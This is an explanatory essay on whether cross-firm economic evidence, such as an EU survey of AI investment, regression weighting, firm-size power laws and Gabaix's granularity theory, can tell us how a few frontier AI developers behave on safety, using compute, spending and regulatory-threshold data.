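# Why evidence from average firms may not generalise to a few frontier AI developers

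## What is being inferred from ordinary firms to frontier developers?

Economists learn how companies respond to rivals, money and regulation mostly by comparing large numbers of them. A *cross-firm study* estimates such a relationship from hundreds or thousands of firms, at one time or over several years. The most capable AI systems come from a handful of *frontier developers*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. People who worry about AI safety want to know how these developers behave under pressure. Because there are so few developers to study, people may turn to evidence about other firms. Whether that evidence applies to frontier developers is a question of *external validity*, the degree to which a finding holds for firms, settings or times other than those studied.

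In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) asked 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries how many of their peers they expected to invest in AI, and how much of their own investment they planned to put into it. The researchers told a random half of the firms how common AI investment already was. From the difference this made, they estimated that a firm which expects one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI raises the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 percentage points. A reader interested in safety might infer from this that firms invest more in AI when their rivals do. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also firms with rivals, the reader might then conclude that they will race one another and cut safety in the rush.

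That conclusion may well be true, but it moves from ordinary firms' investment plans to frontier developers' safety. The firms in the survey had 113 employees on average, more than half had fewer than 15, and they worked in construction, industry, trade and services. The most common reason they gave for using AI was to improve their core processes. A builder who pays for AI software and a company that trains a new model are both "investing in AI", but they are doing different things. Baumann and colleagues also measured only planned investment, so any conclusion about safety is the reader's own inference.

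### What the number means

Cross-firm studies usually use regression, which fits a line, or its equivalent in many variables, to the data. A regression coefficient is the slope of that line. It measures how much the outcome differs, on average, between firms that differ by one unit in some characteristic but are alike in the other characteristics the researchers recorded. The 0.57 is a coefficient, and Baumann and colleagues have good grounds to interpret it as a causal effect because they randomised the information. Many cross-firm studies involve no randomisation, so firms with many rivals may differ from firms with few in ways the researchers did not record.

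Even a sound causal coefficient summarises thousands of firms in one number. If the firms respond differently, that number is a weighted average of their responses, and the weights are not obvious. In *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression*, Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2023) show that an ordinary regression in effect compares two weighted groups, in which some members count double, some hardly at all, and some negatively. In their simulated example, about a health insurance plan, the people who enrolled had an average income of $27,200, but the regression in effect compared groups with an average income of $28,500. They call the population implied by the weights a "hidden population", and it may match no actual group of people. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) describes one factor in the weighting, which is that subgroups count most when about half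 their members received the treatment. The weights do not depend on how much a firm matters to the person reading the result.

Baumann and colleagues note that the 0.57 estimate gives more weight to firms that were most mistaken about their peers and changed their beliefs most when told the facts. A developer that follows its rivals' every release is unlikely to be such a firm.

Suppose, though, that researchers could find the effect at every firm separately. They would still have to decide how to add the effects up. The *average effect* counts each firm once. The *size-weighted effect* counts each firm in proportion to its size, which might be its staff, its sales or its compute (the processing power that it uses to train and run AI models). With $\tau_i$ for the effect at firm $i$, $s_i$ for its size and $n$ for the number of firms:

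$$\text{average effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tau_i \qquad\qquad \text{size-weighted effect}=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\tau_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The choice of weighting can change the result a great deal. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, 18% of American firms used AI in some business function around the turn of 2026. Weighted by employment, the same survey gives 32%, which is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI. The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more and employ most people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts firms with 250 or more employees at 0.9% of all firms and 56.2% of employment. It also cites an employment-weighted figure of 78%, but that comes from a different survey, of executives, so weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%.

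Unlike adoption rates, effects can be negative, so the simple average and the size-weighted average can have opposite signs. Suppose a rival speeds up its releases and 1,000 companies react. Of these, 997 use one unit of compute each and cut their safety testing by 2%. The other three use 1,000 units each. One raises its testing by 10%, another raises it by 4%, and the third cuts it by 2%. The simple average is a cut of about 2%, but the average weighted by compute use is a rise of 2.5%. Neither figure measures the effect at a particular firm. For the large company that cut its testing, the simple average is right only by luck, and the weighted average has the wrong sign.

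Researchers can't always get the size-weighted effect by rerunning the regression with weights. Economists often weight their data to estimate an average effect when units respond differently, but Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, found that weighting sometimes fails to recover that average where practitioners assume it does. Weighting also can't account for a company that isn't in the data.

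So it helps to name the *target population*, meaning the firms one wants to draw a conclusion about. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* gives the classic example of whether experiments on college students hold for the broader public. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) say that researchers *generalise* when they apply a finding from a sample to the population it came from, and *transport* it when they apply it to some other population. Applying a finding from 3,316 European firms to European firms at large is therefore generalising, while applying it to OpenAI is transporting, which Findley and colleagues consider harder.

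### What counts as safety behaviour

*Safety behaviour* is what a developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its models, as distinct from what it says it will do. It includes testing a model before release, delaying a release to test for longer, spending money on security to prevent theft of the model, and keeping a published commitment after it has become expensive to keep. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an example from 2025, when several companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and added safeguards before releasing them.

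Disclosing risks is different from managing them, though outsiders can count disclosures much more easily. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how consistently companies carry out such practices or how well the practices work. A company can disclose a danger without doing anything about it. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but that warning doesn't show how much Anthropic tested its models.

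Published commitments are awkward evidence because they are a form of disclosure, but whether a company keeps them is a question about its behaviour. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the original version, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. After several revisions, the company released a substantially updated third version in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked, fix shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and cited an executive who saw no sense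 in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". These sources are good evidence that a promise changed, but someone would have to measure whether Anthropic now tests less, or releases sooner, than it would have done under the old promise.

AI investment is an even less direct measure of safety. A developer that doubles its budget and keeps the safety share constant doubles its safety spending, but it may also halve the time it leaves for testing. Investment figures alone can't distinguish these two changes.

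### The sceptical argument

The case against carrying results over from ordinary firms has four premises:

1. The researchers behind a cross-firm study estimate an effect for ordinary firms.
2. Frontier developers are absent from the data, or barely count in the estimate.
3. Frontier developers account for most of what matters for severe AI risk.
4. Frontier developers may respond differently from ordinary firms.

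The sceptic concludes that the estimate is a poor guide to what frontier developers will do about safety.

Readers can check the claims about the data study by study. They appear to hold for the European survey, which covers twelve euro-area countries, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin AI applications worldwide. The claim about severe risk is also plausible. Bengio and colleagues devote their whole report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, some of them potentially severe. They add that the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any available to the public.

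It is tempting to stop there, and to say that a study which leaves out the companies that matter most must be wrong about them. But that doesn't follow. Let $w$ be the frontier developers' share of whatever matters, $\tau_F$ the effect at frontier developers and $\tau_O$ the effect at ordinary firms. Someone who uses the ordinary-firm figure for the total is then off by

$$w\,(\tau_F-\tau_O).$$

In the invented example $w$ is about 0.75, the difference between the two effects is 6 points, and the error is 4.5 points. If the two effects were equal, the error would be zero, however large $w$ was, and a survey of bakeries would do perfectly well for OpenAI. The concentration of risk in a few companies makes a mistake costly. It is no evidence that anyone has made one. (The formula also assumes that risk adds up in proportion to size, which is generous, since one developer's single bad decision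 might outweigh everything else.)

The argument rests on the premise that frontier developers may respond differently from ordinary firms. But any group of firms may differ from any other, so the sceptic needs a reason to expect a difference here, and preferably some evidence of one. The survey provides a hint. Baumann and colleagues found a weaker response among firms with above-median sales (0.43) than among those below (0.84), though they warn that the figure for the smaller firms is shaky. If responses keep shrinking with size, frontier developers would hardly react to their rivals at all. But in a sample where the typical firm has fewer than 15 employees, even the larger half are far smaller than OpenAI, so extending the trend to frontier developers is a guess.

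A sceptic who says the estimate is *wrong* for frontier developers has to know that they respond differently from ordinary firms. The weaker claim, that the estimate is *uninformative* about them, requires only that nobody has good grounds to think they respond alike. This claim is much easier to defend, and it leaves open whether frontier developers race and cut safety. The remark about competitors "blazing ahead" bears on that question more directly than data from 3,316 European firms. However, it is only one executive's account of one decision, and a company has obvious reasons to prefer an explanation that points at its rivals.

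### The case for using the evidence anyway

Frontier developers are firms with investors and rivals, and courts can hold them liable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the same form that other American companies file before they sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz concludes that the company wants to sound as much like a normal one as possible, and that it will not slow frontier development on its own. A textbook firm under competition would do much the same. Bengio and colleagues describe ordinary competitive pressure, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to one that is less careful. They also point out that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, even if harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice. On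 this view, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that frontier developers are an exception.

Frontier developers do have some unusual features. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this status obliges it to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. One can't tell from the company's legal form how much this changes what it does.

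Large samples also make it harder to fool oneself. Someone who looks only at Anthropic can explain the end of the pause commitment by pressure from rivals, the coming share sale, or the defects of the old policy, and each explanation fits. With thousands of firms, some under heavy competition and others under little, a researcher can reject explanations that fit only one company. But Findley and colleagues object to the popular belief that large datasets have external validity by design. Adding another 3,000 European firms would make the 0.57 estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate for European firms.

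Much of the harm from AI happens at ordinary firms that use it, and the sceptical argument is weak there. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. For harms of this kind, the target population includes the clinics, banks and shops that deploy AI, so it makes sense to survey ordinary firms. But these firms still depend on the developers. When many businesses build on the same few models, a fault in one model can affect all the businesses that use it. A careful clinic can check the answers it gets, but it has no say in how the developer tested the model.

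## How concentrated are AI compute and investment?

The sceptic's argument works only if frontier developers account for most of what matters for severe AI risk. Nobody can measure risk company by company, so people use computing power and money as proxies. A few companies hold a great deal of both, but their calculated share depends on which total is used as the denominator.

### Power laws and the share of the largest firms

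Economists often describe company sizes with a *power law*. If $S$ is the size of a firm picked at random, then

$$P(S>x)=a\,x^{-\zeta}.$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $\zeta$ (zeta) is the *tail exponent*, which sets how fast very large firms become rare. With $\zeta=1$, half as many firms have more than 2,000 employees as have more than 1,000, and with $\zeta=3$, an eighth as many do. When the exponent is low, the distribution has a *heavy tail*, and a few extreme values make up a large part of the total.

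The share of the largest firms follows from the exponent alone. Let $x_m$ be the size of the smallest firm, which makes $a=x_m^{\zeta}$. A firm is in the top fraction $p$ if it is larger than some size $x_p$, and setting $P(S>x_p)=p$ gives $x_p=x_m\,p^{-1/\zeta}$. In a power law with $\zeta>1$, the firms above any cut-off have an average size of $\zeta/(\zeta-1)$ times that cut-off. So the top group averages $x_p/x_m$ times as much as firms in general, and since it contains a fraction $p$ of them, it holds

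$$p\cdot\frac{x_p}{x_m}=p^{\,1-1/\zeta}$$

of the total. For the top 1% of firms this comes to 5% at $\zeta=3$, 22% at $\zeta=1.5$ and 77% at $\zeta=1.059$.

The last exponent comes from *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001), which used data on all tax-paying firms in the United States and found an exponent very close to 1, the special case known as Zipf's law. The 77% is somewhat too high for an actual economy, because the formula assumes an unlimited number of firms and no maximum size. Cutting the distribution off at the typical size of the largest of five million firms lowers the top 1%'s share to about 61%. At $\zeta=1.5$ the same correction hardly changes the share. The formula breaks down when the exponent is 1 or lower, because the average size is then infinite in theory, and in any real sample it depends on the size of the largest firm. In *Firm Sizes* (2006), Axtell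 points out that under Zipf's law it is hard to say what a "typical" firm is.

### Who uses the compute

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of frontier developers' compute. It converts AI chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, by comparing their theoretical operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five developers used for research, training and *inference* (running finished models for users) in December 2025.

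| Developer | Median estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimates differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had, and a rival is not the best source for that. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its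 chips between its AI labs and other uses, and DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

For nearly all other companies, the corresponding number would be tiny or zero. The 18% of American firms that use AI mostly pay for access to a model that somebody else trained, and even a large retailer that uses AI in every department is a customer rather than a developer. A survey of AI use can't show that training of the most capable models remains with a few companies, even as use spreads through the economy.

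Even so, the five developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to use. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that. If chips take six months instead, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. The rest goes to smaller developers, to image, biology and robotics models, and to the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, among other things.

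In the previous section, the error from using an ordinary-firm estimate was $w(\tau_F-\tau_O)$, and the invented example had $w$ at about 0.75. If total AI compute is the right measure, $w$ is nearer 0.4, and the same 6-point difference in effects produces an error of 2.3 points instead of 4.5. But some of that compute is used for tasks, such as ranking videos, that have little to do with severe risk. Frontier developers account for nearly all the training of the most capable models, more or less by definition, so the sceptic's premise is safe if that is the measure that matters. Because the premise is doubtful for total compute, a sceptic ought to say which measure they mean.

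The leading developers' share of compute is also likely to change. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and it would require data centre construction to continue at an extraordinary rate.

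### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest data centres, and from smaller cloud firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use by frontier developers, and the two groups are partly different companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and DeepMind had to share the rest with search, advertising and other products. Amazon and Microsoft also own very large amounts of compute and have their own AI labs, but Epoch AI judges those labs to be well behind Google's and Meta's.

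Safety behaviour usually depends on the company using the chips, because the company that trains a model decides how long to test it and whether to release it, and the chips' owner generally doesn't. Ranking companies by the chips they own would put Oracle far above Anthropic. Owners still have some leverage, since they can refuse to rent chips to a developer, who may be a rival. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That is around half of what SpaceXAI was using in December 2025, so the lower end of the table's ranking may already be out of date.

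### Spending and funding

Spending figures are newer than chip figures, and they also suggest that Anthropic has been catching up. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, compared with $16.3 billion for OpenAI. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's commitment for all of 2026 was about $50 billion.

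The companies have promised to spend even more. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic told investors in November it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. In the third quarter, the company had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but that is hard to reconcile with You's figure of $10 billion for compute, which is less than the quarter's revenue. Other costs or accounting charges must explain much of the loss.

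Developers in this position depend on outside money and have so far been able to raise it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill*, reports that Anthropic and SpaceX were each valued at around $2 trillion in October, when SpaceX had been public for four months and Anthropic was preparing to list. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Across the industry, Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Much of that money passes through the hyperscalers, so the total does not measure the frontier developers' own investment.

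A firm in the European survey that raises its AI investment may be buying a few more software licences. Anthropic's investment decisions include ordering chips years in advance, based on expected revenue. Anthropic warns in its own filing that this revenue may never arrive.

Chinese developers are the largest gap in these figures. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover five American developers. Its ownership data put mainland Chinese buyers in a single category that excludes compute they rent from foreign clouds, and the headline totals exclude smuggled chips. The table therefore cannot include an estimate for a developer such as DeepSeek. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek's models as not too far behind in quality. Anthropic also describes Chinese AI efforts as trailing closely, and attributes this to evasion of export controls and *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger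 one. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter controls on them, so it is not a neutral source. If it is right, though, a developer can get near the frontier with less compute than the leaders, and a list of the biggest users of chips will miss some of the companies that belong in the target population.

### Do the leaders form a heavy tail?

The five developers in the table are considerably closer in size than Zipf's law predicts, so these estimates can't support the conclusion that AI developers follow a power law, with a few giants far out in the tail. Under Zipf's law, the second-largest company would be about half the size of the largest, the third about a third of its size, and so on. Given OpenAI's 1.74 million, DeepMind would have about 0.87 million and SpaceXAI, in fifth place, about 0.35 million. Both have nearly twice that. OpenAI accounts for 28% of the five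 developers' total, compared with the 44% that Zipf's law would give the largest.

One can estimate the exponent from the table anyway. The standard method compares each company with the smallest one, $x_{\min}$. With $k$ companies above the smallest,

$$\hat\zeta=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(x_i/x_{\min})}.$$

With $k=4$ this gives about 1.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 2.8. At 2.8 the top 1% of firms would hold about 5% of the total, and at 0.35 a single firm could hold more than all the others combined. The interval rules out almost nothing, and it is still too narrow, because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the median estimates or for Epoch AI having picked these five developers because they were at the frontier.

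Five points also could not distinguish a power law from its main competitor, the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. A lognormal can also include very large firms, but far out in the tail they become rare faster than under a power law. Economists have trouble telling the two apart even with complete data. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, analysed confidential Census records of nearly every private American firm with employees, 4.98 million in 2012. A lognormal fitted better than a power law, even far into the upper tail, and they say this overturns Axtell's result. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of about 0.6, which would imply an infinite average firm size. They object that earlier researchers had fitted straight lines to logarithmic plots, a test that a lognormal can easily pass.

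The lognormal describes the millions of small firms well, but it makes the largest firms too small. With the parameters that Kondo and colleagues estimated for 2012, the median firm has about four employees and the top 1% of firms have just under 30% of all jobs. In Allen's figures, the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees have 56%. Kondo and colleagues matched the employment shares much better with a hybrid, in which a firm's size is a lognormal quantity multiplied by a power-law one.

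The shape of the tail matters less for which firms a study covers than for Gabaix's theory that shocks to single large firms can move a whole economy. Whether or not the sizes of AI developers follow a power law, a company that spends $10 billion on compute in three months is far larger than a firm with four employees or the average firm in the European survey.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which companies count as frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, such a model. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier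 developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one, for example because very many businesses use it.

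The leading developers easily exceed California's revenue threshold. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion, 80 and 130 times the threshold. The compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations applies to a single training run, not a company's whole fleet, and is low compared with the fleets in the table. If chips run at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, OpenAI's December 2025 fleet could perform that many operations in less than two days, and a company with a hundredth of that fleet would need under six months.

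Surprisingly, many leading models fall below California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN’s Shortform*, relays the company's clarification that the count includes the later stages of training, so the models don't fall below the threshold because those stages were left out. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may exceed the threshold, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. One model above the threshold is enough to make the company a frontier developer in California, even though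 many of its models would not be frontier models.

Compute is therefore an imperfect marker of capability. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended $10^{25}$ since June, although it expected the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. That expectation is some evidence that Anthropic's recommendation is sincere, but a lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors, for whom compliance is a heavier burden. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks made this objection in October to a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic.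 He argued that the bill's $10^{25}$ threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Other technical measures have similar problems. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports almost identical losses for three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because later training had improved them. A researcher who selected frontier developers by loss would have seen almost no progress over those three releases. Selecting by compute might now leave out a company that had found a way to train with less of it.

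## What does granularity theory show, and does it apply to safety?

A study that leaves out a few frontier developers loses little if their decisions average out with everyone else's. Economists long assumed that events at individual firms, such as a strike or a hit product, cancel out across the millions of firms in an economy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that they need not cancel out if some firms are very large. *Granularity* is the condition in which events at single large firms visibly move the total because they do not average out. For example, according to an OECD analysis that Gabaix cites, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's economic growth in 2000.

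### From one firm to the whole economy

Gabaix starts with an imaginary economy of $N$ firms that have no dealings with each other. Firm $i$ produces $S_i$, and total output is $Y$. Each year a firm's output changes by a random percentage with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ (its volatility), and one firm's luck has no connection with another's. Growth in total output is then the sum of the firms' growth rates, each multiplied by the firm's share $S_i/Y$. The variances of unconnected quantities add up, and multiplying a quantity by a share multiplies its variance by the share squared. So if every firm has the same volatility $\sigma$, the volatility of total output is

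$$\sigma_Y=\sigma h, \qquad h=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{S_i}{Y}\right)^2}.$$

The quantity $h$ is the square root of the Herfindahl index, a common measure of market concentration. It equals 1 if one firm produces everything and $1/\sqrt N$ if all $N$ firms are the same size. The quantity $1/h^2$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same $h$.

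A million equal firms have an $h$ of 0.1%. If each had a volatility of about 12% a year, which is Gabaix's estimate for the largest American firms, total output would vary by only about 0.012% a year. Real economies vary by around 1% or more, so economists usually look for causes that affect all firms at once, such as oil prices or interest rates.

Differences in size don't change this conclusion by themselves. As long as the variance of firm sizes is finite, $h$ still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Under a power law with a tail exponent $\zeta$ below 2, the variance is infinite in theory, and $h$ falls more slowly. To see why, set the constant in the power law to 1, so that a firm exceeds size $x$ with probability $x^{-\zeta}$. Among $N$ firms, about one will exceed the size at which this probability is $1/N$, so the largest firm has a size of roughly $N^{1/\zeta}$. If $\zeta$ is above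 1, total output grows in proportion to $N$. The largest firm's share therefore falls in proportion to

$$\frac{N^{1/\zeta}}{N}=N^{-(1-1/\zeta)},$$

and $h$ falls at the same rate, since the few largest firms supply most of the sum of squares. With $\zeta=1.5$, it takes eight times as many firms to halve $h$, compared with four times as many under ordinary averaging.

Under Zipf's law, where $\zeta=1$, the largest firm has a size of about $N$ and the average firm about $\ln N$. Total output is then about $N\ln N$, so the largest firm's share is about $1/\ln N$. Going from a thousand firms to a million only halves this share, whereas it divides $1/\sqrt N$ by about 32.

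These formulas give the rate at which $h$ falls, and Gabaix used simulations to find the typical value of $h$. With a million firms under Zipf's law, the median $h$ was 12%, which makes the volatility of total output about 1.4%.

That figure depends on the shape of the tail. Gabaix says that a lognormal distribution with a high enough variance would give much the same results. But the lognormal that Kondo and colleagues fitted to American data gives an $h$ of only about 0.5% with a million firms.

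| Sizes of a million firms | $h$ | Volatility of total output |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.1% | 0.012% |
| Lognormal, top 1% with 30% of the total | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Zipf's law | 12% | 1.4% |

Since that lognormal makes the largest firms too small, calculating $h$ from actual sales is safer. Gabaix did this and got 5.3% for the United States in 2008, and an average of 22% across countries. The American figure implies a productivity volatility of 0.63%. Firms also use more labour and capital when productivity rises, and Gabaix allows for this with a multiplier of 2.6, which brings the volatility of GDP to 1.7%, about what economists observe. The close match depends partly on the multiplier, which is an average of three theoretical values between 1.5 and 4.5. The lowest value would give a GDP volatility of just under 1%, and the highest almost 3%.

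### The granular residual

A calculation of this kind shows that large firms could move the economy. To find out whether they do, Gabaix built a measure called the *granular residual* from the hundred largest listed American firms outside energy and finance, for each year from 1951 to 2008:

$$\Gamma_t=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{S_{i,t-1}}{Y_{t-1}}\,(g_{it}-\bar g_t).$$

Here $S_{i,t-1}$ is the firm's sales in the previous year, $Y_{t-1}$ is GDP in that year, $g_{it}$ is the growth in the firm's sales per worker, and $\bar g_t$ is the average growth among the top firms. Subtracting the average is meant to remove the growth common to the top firms and leave the part specific to each firm.

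Gabaix gives an example in which one firm produces half of all output and a million tiny firms produce the rest. Growth rates have a standard deviation of 10%. One year GDP rises by 3%, the big firm grows by 6%, and the 99 small firms with good data grow by about 0% on average. If a common shock had lifted every firm by 3%, the 99 small firms' own shocks must have averaged -3 percentage points. But the average of 99 such shocks has a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so this would happen roughly once in 700 years. It is far more likely that the big firm's growth came from a shock of its own. The granular residual is half of 6%, or 3%, which accounts for all of GDP growth.

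If only economy-wide shocks mattered, the residual would have no relation to GDP growth. In the American data, the residuals for the current year and the two years before account for 38% of the variation in the growth of GDP per head, or 35% after correcting for the number of variables. When Gabaix compared each firm with others in its own industry, the figure rose to 51%. He summarises the results as about one-third.

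The ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970 is an example of how one firm can affect GDP. The company's sales per worker fell by 17.9% that year while the average in its industry rose by 2.6%, a gap of 20.5 points. General Motors' sales had been 2.47% of GDP the year before, so the strike directly lowered GDP by about 0.49%. That is about a sixth of the shortfall in growth, which was 3 points below average that year. The strike explains about half the shortfall if, as Gabaix's regressions suggest, each firm-level shock eventually moves GDP by three times its direct effect. The winding down of the Vietnam War is another possible explanation, but Gabaix points out that total government spending barely changed as a share of GDP. Economists have since used firm-specific events like this strike to estimate causal effects, a method known as granular instrumental variables.

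Gabaix *winsorises* the growth rates, which means he keeps extreme observations but caps them at 20 points above or below the average. General Motors' 20.5 points therefore count as 20. He does not winsorise the firms' sizes, so General Motors keeps its full weight of 2.47% of GDP. Capping the sizes would have removed most of the inequality that makes $h$ large.

### Disputes about the size of the effect

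Even a cap on growth rates may matter more than it seems. Gabaix reports that the exact cut-off makes little difference, but when other economists later reran similar regressions with no cap, the share of variation explained fell from 43% to 17%. When they also measured each firm against the average of the whole sample instead of the top hundred, the share fell to 7% and the result was no longer statistically significant. A cap is defensible because a merger can make a company's recorded sales jump without anyone producing more. Still, the theory is about large events at large firms, so it is awkward that it works best when the largest events have been reduced.

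Researchers also disagree about whether large firms are as volatile as small ones. Gabaix's main model assumes that they are. In that model, if Walmart doubles its number of stores, the company is no steadier than before, because the new stores share the fortunes of the old ones. If the stores were independent businesses, their gains and losses would partly cancel, and a firm 64 times as large would be an eighth as volatile. Earlier research on listed American firms found that volatility falls by about half for the same increase in size. Yeh (2021), in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, used confidential Census data on all American employers and found that volatility falls steeply with size. With this correction, shocks to individual firms explain at most 15% of the fluctuations in the American economy, compared with about 35% in earlier studies.

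French evidence gives more support to Gabaix's assumption that volatility does not fall with firm size. In *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025) found that French manufacturers' volatility falls steeply with size only up to annual sales of about €350,000, roughly as fast as it would if firms were collections of independent units. Above that it nearly levels off. Since granularity depends on the largest firms, Gabaix's assumption would then be close to true for the firms that matter. The study covers only manufacturers in one country, though, and Yeh's 15% is the better guide to the United States.

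A firm's own shock is also hard to distinguish from a common shock that hits it unusually hard. When oil prices rose in 1974, General Motors suffered more than most companies because its cars used a lot of petrol. The 1974 granular residual attributes a loss of 0.39% of GDP to General Motors, although the cause was the price of oil. Gabaix says that 1974 was probably not a granular year. He also tested whether firms' exposure to common shocks varies with size and found that allowing for this changed little, but he concedes that no method solves the problem in general and calls his results provisional.

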